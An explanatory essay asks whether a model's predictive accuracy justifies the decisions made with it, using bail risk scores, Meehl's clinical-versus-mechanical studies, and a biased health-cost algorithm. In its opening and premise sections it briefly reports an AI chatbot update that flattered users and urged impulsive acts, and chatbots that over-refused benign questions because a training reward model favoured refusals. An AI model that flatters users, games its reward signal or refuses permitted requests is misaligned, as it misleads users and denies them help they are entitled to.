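# Whether predictive accuracy justifies an AI system's decisions

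## The argument from accuracy and the premises it leaves out

Courts, hospitals, employers and AI companies use predictive models to make or guide decisions, and defenders of those decisions often cite the model's accuracy. The argument from accuracy is the inference that decisions based on a model are justified because the model is accurate. Predictive accuracy is how well a model's outputs match the outcomes its developers built it to predict, on cases it wasn't trained on. Accuracy matters because decisions based on bad predictions tend to go badly, but the inference needs several further premises to get from a fact about a model to a judgment about what someone did with it.

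### Three cases

In New Jersey, a judge deciding whether to hold a defendant in jail until trial receives a report from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that computes risk scores from the defendant's age and criminal history. A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a future outcome is for a given person. The PSA rates the risks of missing court and of new criminal activity from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for violence. The New Jersey Judiciary's *Criminal Justice Reform in New Jersey* (2023), a brochure for the public, calls the tool "proven" and its output "scientific data", but also stresses that only a judge can decide.

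In 2017 prosecutors asked to detain Jonathan Mercedes, whom police had linked to a shooting and then arrested in a car that held 349 bags of heroin. His second PSA report scored him 5 for risk of missing court and 6 for risk of new crime, and recommended against release. The trial judge declined to detain him. In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back and left in place an order blocking his release. The same ruling covers Hassan Travis, who scored 1, the lowest possible, on both scales. His report also recommended against release, because he was charged with robbery, and the trial judge listed that recommendation among the reasons for detaining him. The report therefore combines a prediction with a rule added by officials, and evidence of accuracy supports only the prediction.

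In chatbot training, a reward model learns from human comparisons to score an AI system's answers, and developers then use its scores to train that system. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that developers had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes weakened the main signal, which had kept the flattery in check. The clicks did carry information, and OpenAI called the signal "often useful". Reward models proper have accuracy figures, as risk scores do. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*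 (2026) reports one that reaches 86.83% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better answer the higher score.

An AI judge is an AI system that grades, reviews or flags the outputs of another AI system. In an experiment in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four AI judges compared a language model's answers after a round of training with those of the untrained version, with the labels hidden. By majority vote, the judges favoured the trained version in 63.3% of comparisons and the untrained version in 13.3%. Human annotators favoured the trained version in 50.7% and the untrained version in 8.7%, with more ties. The paper presents the result as a diagnostic check because the annotators were not experts and the sample was small. A team that released models whenever the judges favoured them, because the judges had agreed with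 people, would be relying on the argument from accuracy.

### What the figures measure

"Accurate" can refer to many different measurements. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) work through 32 of them on a single dataset in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data come from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. To use such a model, doctors need a threshold, the estimated probability above which they act. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, and missed the other 20 malignant tumours.

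| Measure | Definition | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the model classifies correctly | 79% |
| Sensitivity | Share of cases with the outcome that the model flags | 95% |
| Specificity | Share of cases without the outcome that the model leaves unflagged | 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged cases that do have the outcome | 72% |
| Ranking accuracy (AUC) | Chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it | 0.91 |
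| Calibration | Among cases given a score of 30%, the outcome occurs about 30% of the time, and likewise for other scores | Scores too low: 23% more cancers than they implied |

AUC stands for "area under the curve"; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. If someone divided all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100, the women's ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold. Conversely, a model that gave every woman in the study a 49% chance of cancer would be well calibrated there but could not tell any two women apart.

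The figure of 49% is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the predicted outcome occurs, and it is unusually high. With a base rate of 1%, 1,000 of every 100,000 cases would have the outcome. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would correctly flag 900 of them but wrongly flag 9,900 of the other 99,000, so only about 8% of its 10,800 flags would be right. The test's accuracy would be 90%, lower than the 99% accuracy of a rule that always answers "no".

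The test is still informative. A flag raises the chance of the outcome from 1% to about 8%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%, since only 100 of the 89,200 unflagged cases are true cases. The always-no rule identifies no true cases, but it is more accurate than the test because accuracy counts all errors equally and the test's false alarms outnumber its missed cases by 99 to 1.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general formula. A test's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it flags cases with the outcome divided by the rate at which it flags cases without it, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. Multiply the odds before the test by this ratio to get the odds after a flag:

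(1/99) × 9 = 1/11

Odds of 1 to 11 equal a probability of 1 in 12, which matches the 8% found by counting. For a flag to be right half the time at a 1% base rate, the likelihood ratio would have to be 99. Real instruments have much lower ratios. Using data from Broward County, Florida, Pollanen estimates that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, has a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for violent reoffending. At the dataset's base rate of 17.3%, 47% of the tool's "high risk" flags were right. At a base rate of 3%, which is typical for violent rearrest before trial, the same ratio would make about 12% of flags right. The problem is smaller for more common outcomes, such as rearrest for any offense, which happens in 20–30% of cases.

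AUC does not show any of this, because it does not change when the outcome becomes rarer. Pollanen estimates that a model with an AUC of 0.70 might be right in 70% of the cases it flags when the base rate is 50%, but in 10% when the base rate is 3%. Pollanen therefore calls AUC misleading, while Van Calster and colleagues say that charge is groundless because AUC properly measures ranking. The two sides disagree mostly about what is to blame when people misread AUC. Van Calster and colleagues also hold that no AUC value makes a model useful, and that good ranking and calibration do not justify concluding that a model should guide surgery.

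### Three things "justified" can mean

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness and machine learning, gives the hypothetical example of a defendant whom a court flags as likely to miss his hearing. The system scored him on the behaviour of others like him, but he fully intends to appear.

The court may have a justified belief about him. If the score is well calibrated for people in his position, and the court knows nothing else relevant, it can reasonably take the score as his chance of missing the hearing. Accuracy figures are direct evidence that such a belief is justified. But the belief they support is usually weaker than the label. In the 1% example, they support "about an 8% chance" rather than "this one will".

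The court may also have a justified policy. A policy is a rule for handling everyone, such as "require bail above a score of 4", and justifying it means showing that it does better across all cases than the alternative rules. That requires facts about bail and its drawbacks that no test of the model provides.

A decision can also be justified in the sense that the court can justify it to the man himself. He can grant that the belief is sound and that the policy reduces missed hearings, and still ask why he should bear the burden. The chapter argues that when stakes are high, decision-makers owe some justification of their scheme out of respect for the people it affects. People disagree about whether a good policy meets this obligation. Some think that once the rule is the best available for everyone, there is nothing further to say to any one person, while others think the man is owed a reason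 that concerns him.

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, distinguish "mathematical legitimacy", which is accuracy on a given problem, from "social legitimacy", the rationale for letting that problem control an opportunity. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe how the first can be mistaken for the second in hiring. A model accurately predicts how long employees stay, and an employer reads one applicant's low forecast as a lack of diligence and rejects the application. The model's accuracy applies only to the retention forecast, so it does not show that the applicant lacks diligence or that rejection was the right response.

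There is also a logical reason to keep the senses apart. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) points out that anyone who judges a prediction by the decisions it will lead to cannot then use it to justify those decisions without arguing in a circle.

### The full argument

With the missing steps written in, the argument from accuracy starts from a model that has done well on test cases and needs seven more premises:

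1. The accuracy figure holds where the decision-maker uses the model.
2. The target, meaning the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, is what the decision should turn on.
3. Acting on the prediction does more good than the alternatives.
4. The accuracy survives when people or AI systems optimise against the score.
5. Someone can check the score.
6. The score is adequate ground for treating this person in this way.
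7. Nobody affected has an undefeated claim to a decision on a different basis.

Only then does it follow that the decisions are justified, in all three senses.

Premise 1 is easy to overlook because an accuracy figure looks like a property of the model. *Statistical Leadership of What?* (2026) gives the example of 99% accuracy, which describes only the tested cases. That the next case is ordinary enough to rely on the model is a separate claim. This premise can go unnoticed when a model is reused. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a language model, uses an existing open reward model, so any accuracy the reward model's developers measured has to carry over to a system they did not build it for.

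Premise 2 concerns what the model learned to predict. Courts care about crime, for instance, but the records contain arrests, which Mukundan and colleagues note also depend on surveillance and detection. Premise 3 concerns the effects of intervening. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Triage Score* that a risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes. The same high score can therefore cover a defendant for whom cash bail would prevent a crime, one for whom it would make no difference and one for whom it would make a crime more likely.

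In premise 4, "optimise against" means to search for whatever raises the score. Training optimises against a reward model by design. In one set of experiments, *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found chatbots that refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The reward model used in training, which scored harmlessness, rewarded these refusals. A second reward model that was not used in training penalised them.

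Premise 5 requires a person or procedure that can find a mistake. The PSA report lists its nine inputs, and Mercedes's second report recorded one of them as a charge pending at the time of the alleged drug offence. The trial judge checked this input and concluded that the shooting charges did not count as pending, and the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that the report was mistaken. The judge could not have checked the input if the report had given only a score.

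The last two premises concern the person the decision affects. Bare statistical evidence, which consists only of how often something is true of a group the person belongs to, calls premise 6 into question. Premise 7 allows that even if a score is adequate ground by itself, someone might have a right that nothing weightier overrides to have the matter decided another way. The court in Travis's case set a rule of this kind when it held that a recommendation against release based only on the type of charge cannot by itself justify detention, except for two kinds of charge for which the statute presumes it. This limit comes from the statute, so a more accurate forecast from the charge would not remove it.

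How much each premise matters depends on the case. When developers train a chatbot, nobody is on trial, so premise 6 matters little and premise 4 matters a great deal. At a detention hearing, the reverse is closer to the truth. When an AI judge approves work that nobody else reads, premise 5 matters most. Someone who thinks a good policy is the only possible justification will want to drop premises 6 and 7, or include them in premise 3 as drawbacks to weigh.

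Other published lists overlap with this one. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) names the conditions under which data support a consequential decision, including conditions on the target, the assumptions, the losses from error and who is accountable. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) uses the theory of valid measurement to develop questions to ask about a proposed tool. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies seven recurring flaws in systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures, and argues that any such system should be considered illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids them.

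That default is harder to defend if it applies only to machines. A judge without a tool also makes predictions, usually with no accuracy figure, and Pollanen's formula applies to human judgment as much as to software. Premise 3 is a comparison between alternatives, one of which is the unaided judge.

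## The case for relying on the more accurate method

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, spent four decades comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas and concluded that it is wrong for experts to ignore a formula that predicts better than they do. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) note that the stakes of such predictions can include prisoners' freedom and the safety of their possible victims. They write that using the less efficient of two procedures in these cases is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical".

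In a comparative version of the argument from accuracy, a formula can be wrong a third of the time and still be the better choice if the expert who would otherwise decide is wrong more often.

### Formulas against experts

In "clinical" prediction, as Meehl used the term, a person weighs the facts in their head, perhaps after discussing them with colleagues. In "mechanical" prediction, a fixed procedure combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same answer. The procedure may be an equation, a table of past frequencies or a computer program. The two methods differ in how they combine the facts, and either can use facts of any kind. A formula can include, for example, a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

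The earliest comparison of a formula with expert judgement that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each of 3,000 Illinois parolees had. Three prison psychiatrists, who also made predictions, were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable share of the cases undecided. By 1954, when Meehl published a book on the question, there were about 20 such studies, and the formula had equalled or beaten the experts in all of them.

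The standard evidence is now *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour going back to the 1920s. It included a study only if clinicians and a formula had made predictions about the same people and the clinicians had at least as much information as the formula. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more. The 136 studies that qualified provided 617 comparisons, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis and parole violation to business failure. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians'.

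Grove and Meehl compared formulas with clinicians in 136 studies, counting a difference only if it was about as large as the gap between being right 50% of the time and 60% of the time. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were ties. The eight studies that favored clinicians had nothing obvious in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference to how clinicians did against the formula. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate, so the advantage is very consistent but not large.

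Equations can predict better than people partly because people are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg took 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted an equation to imitate each clinician's ratings. Every one of the 29 equations predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. Each equation weighted the test results as its clinician did, flaws included, but applied those weights the same way every time. The effect is small, but researchers have reproduced it in 15 studies.

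### The broken leg

Grove and Meehl defend using group statistics to make decisions about individuals, against clinicians' frequent objection that they deal with one unique person. They give the example of a patient who asks how often an operation works and how many people die of it. A physician who replied that the patient is unique and shouldn't want to be a mere statistic would be avoiding a reasonable question.

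Defenders of the more accurate method take a narrower objection more seriously. Suppose an equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then we learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. That fact should obviously override the equation's prediction. Experts say they also notice rare, decisive facts that no formula includes.

Grove and Meehl's reply is mostly arithmetic. If a clinician and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 800, their hit rates on those 800 are identical. On each of the other 200, exactly one of them is right, so a clinician who was right on more than 100 would be more accurate overall. Studies have repeatedly found that clinicians are not more accurate overall, so when they depart from the formula, they are usually right no more than half the time.

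Grove and Meehl point out a gap in this argument. Some disagreements with the formula come from a special fact that the clinician spotted, and others come from the clinician's inconsistency. Good overrides could be mixed in with a larger number of careless ones, so telling clinicians never to override might make things worse. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

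### Bail in New York City

The best-known modern comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who used records of bail decisions in New York City. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that bail suits this comparison because the law restricts these judges to questions of risk. A decision to jail someone is therefore a fairly direct sign of what the judge predicted, unlike a decision at sentencing, where judges also weigh punishment and deterrence.

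Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. They then asked what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. The team could therefore use the lenient judges' records to see how defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed behave when released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

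In the simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The model could also reduce racial disparities at the same time.

The study also shows where the judges went wrong. Strict judges drew their additional detainees from across the range of predicted risk instead of jailing the next riskiest defendants. Judges also gave heavy weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, repeating Goldberg's result from 48 years earlier.

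These gains are simulated, and the figures are upper limits. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Letting a model decide the cases where those mistakes occur gave better results than leaving every case to the judges. Letting it decide every case was better only under some views of how to weigh jailing against crime. These findings support Meehl's position for some cases but do not settle whether it holds for the others.

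### How good is COMPAS?

Kleinberg and colleagues built their model for research, while the tools courts use are mostly older and simpler. Sarah Desmarais and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reviewed six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS and the PSA, and found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with workers recruited online who had no expertise. The workers read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of the workers was right about 67%. Alongside this result, *Psychological AI* notes that courts had used COMPAS, which has more than 130 undisclosed variables, to assess more than a million defendants.

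Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, however, that the workers were told immediately whether each answer was right, and that people did considerably worse in studies without this feedback. The workers were also helped by a short summary of a few relevant facts, which a judge has to pick out from police reports, victim statements and the defendant's manner in court.

Dressel and Farid also found that a formula with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was as accurate as COMPAS. This weakens the case for buying COMPAS but not Meehl's position, since a two-input formula is still mechanical prediction.

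Models can do better than COMPAS. *Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour* reports an average AUC of 0.85 for its machine-learning models, compared with 0.74 across earlier machine-learning models of reoffending. That comparison does not include professionals who know the adolescents. For courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review finds mixed results on whether people or algorithms perform better, both in the laboratory and in real records.

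### A trial in real hearings

All of these studies compare a model with a person, but in court the judge usually sees the model's output and then decides. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested that arrangement in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, they randomized whether the judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation before choosing between cash bail and release without a deposit. They counted two kinds of error: requiring bail from someone who would have behaved anyway, and releasing someone who then missed court or committed a crime.

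The PSA made no detectable difference to the error rate. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases without it and in just over 75% with it. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. Both papers use interim data.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the court had followed the PSA, it would have required bail from more people who did not need it. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the study, D'Amour (2025) explains that such an estimate has to be a range, because when the judge required bail and the algorithm would have released the person, nobody can observe how that person would have behaved if released. For violent crime, the range still favoured the judge if a needless bail order is at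 least about a third as bad as a wrong release. The PSA did not come out ahead at any weighting that the team tried. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge when the team gave it the PSA's inputs and asked it to decide.

The PSA's poor performance in Dane County does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared their model with judges at the same rate of jailing. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Much of the PSA's poor performance may come from that harsher threshold rather than from bad predictions. Only 5% of the cases led to new violent crime, so a rule that requires bail in 36% of them will almost certainly impose most of that bail on people who would not have been violent.

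The trial does undermine the hope that giving judges an accurate score is enough to improve their decisions. Judges can ignore the score or follow it in the wrong cases, and it may sway them for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges got recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, apparently because judges who had followed the algorithm would take less of the blame if the defendant went on to commit a violent crime.

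There is also some evidence on whether people can recognize "broken legs", the decisive facts that an algorithm doesn't take into account. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025), whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. The minority who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release people whose case files showed aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some people can recognize a broken leg, while others mistake less relevant facts for one.

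### Reliability as a justification

Reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that Alvin Goldman developed, fits Meehl's attitude well. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know why the process works. Someone who counts two and two and gets four is justified in believing the answer without a theory of arithmetic, because counting small numbers is reliable.

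Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted this to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). Some simulations are too complex for anyone to follow from start to finish. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that researchers may still be justified in believing the results as long as the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the view to machine learning. His opponents hold that people can justify believing an algorithm's output only by tracing how the algorithm produced it.

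This seems to give the argument from accuracy direct philosophical support, but Durán denies that high accuracy is enough. He discusses a 2016 model by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that sorted more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal" from facial features alone. Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán treats as being right 95% of the time, although AUC is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained the model, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result reflected some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still thinks nobody is justified in believing that a man is a criminal because of his face. He notes that Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted the planets' positions well, even though it wrongly placed the earth at the centre of the universe.

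Besides accuracy, Durán wants a set of "reliability indicators". These include formal methods and performance metrics, but also the competence of the people who built and maintain the algorithm, and a research community able to accept or reject its results. He compares the algorithm to a microscope, which people trust partly because its makers relied on the laws of optics. Under his reliabilism, users don't have to understand the algorithm's inner workings, but someone must still know enough about the subject to judge whether the pattern it finds is the right sort of thing to rely on.

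In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the bioethicist Alex John London argues that medicine already relies on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still give lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it helps. London thinks that where theories of disease are weak, careful testing of a method matters more than being able to explain it. Medical history supports this view. Grove and Meehl observe that until about 1890 most of what physicians did was useless or harmful, even though they had plenty of clinical experience to support it.

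The comparison with drugs is a good answer to people who reject every black box, but it gives less support to relying on accuracy alone. A drug trial measures whether patients who get the drug do better than patients who don't, while an accuracy test measures only whether predictions match outcomes. For a risk score, the closest equivalent to a drug trial is the one in Dane County, and a result like that would not make a strong case for using a drug.

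### Reliable over which cases?

Reliabilism faces the well-known generality problem: any single act of belief-forming belongs to many types of process, each with its own success rate. When a judge in Florida reads a woman's COMPAS score for violence, the process could be described as using COMPAS, using it on women, using it in Florida, using it to predict violence, or using it several years after its developers collected their data. Reliabilism alone does not determine which of these has to be reliable for the judge's belief to be justified. Durán, following the philosopher William Alston, writes of reliability over "an appropriate range of cases", so whether a method counts as reliable depends largely on which cases are appropriate. Wu and Zhang's model was reliable on their photographs, but nobody had shown that it was reliable on people in general.

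A related practical problem, which statisticians call the reference-class problem, arises when Grove and Meehl ask for the probability that Meehl will die within the year. They start with the figure for white men aged 75. It rises when they add that he has a damaged heart valve, falls when they add that he walks five miles a day and has stopped smoking, and rises again when they add that he has an enlarged left ventricle. Each figure is correct for its own class. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class with enough people for a stable figure, but "enough" is a matter of degree, and the number of classes grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 classes.

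This problem weakens a comparative argument less, because unaided experts also learned from some people and now judge others. Grove and Meehl add that a formula that beat clinicians by 20% elsewhere could lose half of that lead in a new clinic and still be ahead. If the model does better than the expert under every plausible definition of the reference class, it doesn't matter which definition is correct.

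Which method is more accurate can depend on the group of cases. In Dane County the PSA did worse than the judge overall, but for white arrestees, and for women, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not tell which was better at predicting missed hearings or new crime. Angelova found that the algorithm was more accurate than the weaker judges and less accurate than the stronger ones. A claim that one method is more accurate therefore has to specify the cases, the court and the judges. A court choosing a policy can compare the methods on the cases it expects to handle, but the result may not satisfy a defendant who belongs to a group on which the model does badly.

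### A duty or only a permission?

Meehl claims that using the better method is a duty. An admissions committee cannot both accept and reject the same applicant, so when it disagrees with the equation, someone has to choose between them. Choosing the one that is more often wrong means accepting extra mistakes, and other people suffer the consequences. Robert Holt, who argued with Meehl about this for 40 years, eventually conceded that clinicians who think they can out-predict a suitably programmed computer are foolish and "at times unethical". The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao makes a similar comparative argument for using accurate algorithms in court.

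Grove and Meehl are especially critical of the complaint that formulas are cold and degrade the patient. They reply that caring about someone means wanting what is good for that person, and that a practitioner who picks the worse method because it feels warmer is using the patient for the practitioner's own comfort. This argument is strong when the prediction is meant to benefit the patient, but a court detains a defendant for the good of other people. A duty to use the more accurate method in court therefore has to rest on fewer victims or fewer needless detentions, which is why Kleinberg's estimate of up to 41.9% fewer detentions matters as much as his estimate of up to 24.7% less crime.

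Some people would say courts have no duty to use the more accurate method because they should not be predicting defendants' risk at all. Dressel told Yale Scientific that pretrial decisions shouldn't depend on anyone's risk, since nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial. If she is right, even the most accurate forecast of risk is not a reason to detain someone before trial.

The size of the advantage also matters. In the 64 studies where formulas and clinicians tied, Grove and Meehl favor the formula because it is usually cheaper. Saving money is a good reason to use a formula, but a clinician who keeps using equally accurate judgment has not wronged a patient. The law has so far come closer to permitting the use of formulas than to requiring it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS scores but did not require judges to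 follow them.

A duty to use the more accurate method seems right under narrower conditions than Meehl stated. The outcome that the model predicts has to be the proper basis for the decision, and the model has to have beaten the existing method on similar cases by a margin that matters to the people affected. An institution that knows these conditions are met and carries on as before owes those people an explanation. New York's bail records come fairly close to meeting the conditions, at least for the judges who make systematic mistakes, but the Dane County trial doesn't.

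Even where the evidence is mixed, decision-makers have at least a duty to check how accurate their methods are. Meehl (1997), in *Credentialed Persons, Credentialed Knowledge*, calls it unethical for psychologists to pretend that clinical experience makes quantitative research on their methods unnecessary. He and Grove thought such checks would take little work, since a clinic would only need someone to count its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. Courts would find this harder, but judges who trust their experience and companies that sell risk scores have the same duty.

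## What an accuracy figure leaves out

An accuracy figure depends on which outcome the testers chose and whose outcomes they could see. A model can do well on the test and still be wrong about the outcome the decision-maker cares about, or about the people the decision-maker will use it on.

### When the target is a stand-in

Psychologists who design tests use the term "construct" for what a test is meant to measure, usually something that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. A test has construct validity if it measures its construct. Coston and colleagues apply the idea to predictive models. They say a model is valid only if it predicts what its users think it predicts.

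Risk scores for defendants often predict rearrest rather than reoffending, because nobody has a record of every crime. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods 300 of every 1,000 released defendants reoffend, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and a third in the second. The rearrest rates are then 15% and 10%. A model that gives those two figures as its scores is perfectly calibrated for rearrest, but anyone who reads them as risks of reoffending will wrongly conclude that people in the first neighbourhood reoffend more. Testing the model on more cases would not reveal the mistake, because the new data would also record only arrests. Coston and colleagues cite evidence of a similar pattern in real arrests, which show racial disparities even for crimes that different racial groups commit at similar rates.

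It can help to check a tool's scores against a second measure of what it is meant to predict. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to decide which reports of child abuse to investigate, predicts whether officials will remove a child from home. Removal is an official decision and doesn't directly measure harm. But Coston and colleagues describe a study in which children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. This is evidence for using removal as a proxy for harm, although hospital records would miss a lot of neglect.

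### Cost as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the many independent measures of illness in medical records to examine a commercial model that US health systems rely on to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, and primary care doctors were asked to consider anyone above the 55th.

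The team had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the model's inputs and target, and the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs, which outside researchers rarely get to see together. The model did not use race, and its target was each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average, and care for White patients $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

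The gap arises because spending on Black patients is $1,801 a year lower than spending on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including discrimination, distrust of the health system, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance. A model that predicts cost accurately has to reproduce this difference in spending, so making it more accurate would not have removed the bias.

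To see how much the bias affected enrolment, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not raise it that far, because the simulation used illnesses from the year being predicted. So the team also trained three new models in the same way, each with a different target, and looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3%.

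| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict every outcome reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last. Someone who compared the models by how well they predict cost would choose the first. The Society of Actuaries used that measure to evaluate the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including the one in the study.

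Cost was a defensible target, because the programmes exist partly to save money. Illness is also a stand-in, since the sickest patients are not always the ones extra care would help most, but it is much closer to the stated purpose of finding patients with complex health needs.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the model's manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then had the model predict a combination of health and cost, and changed nothing else in the method. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

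### Outcomes that nobody sees

Obermeyer's team could look up what happened to every patient. Courts, lenders and employers usually see outcomes only for the people they released, lent to or hired. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it can distort an accuracy figure.

1. A hundred defendants look identical in a court's records. The judge, who also sees them in person, jails 40 who seem dangerous and releases 60.
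2. Six of the 60 commit a new crime. Nobody knows what the other 40 would have done.
3. Developers train a model on the released defendants, and it learns to give people with this record a 10% risk.
4. They test it on other defendants whom the court released. About 10% of those with this record commit a new crime, so the model looks well calibrated.
5. The court starts using the model for everyone, including the kind of defendant whom the judge used to jail.

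If 20 of the 40 jailed defendants would have committed a crime, the true risk for the whole group is 26%. A court that trusted the score and released all 100 would see 26 crimes instead of six. If the judge's impressions were worthless, the true risk might be 10%, but the court's records would be the same in both cases.

Lenders have the same problem, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Coston and colleagues report earlier work in which a lending model's disparities between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. An audit that uses only approved loans can therefore make a model look fairer than it is.

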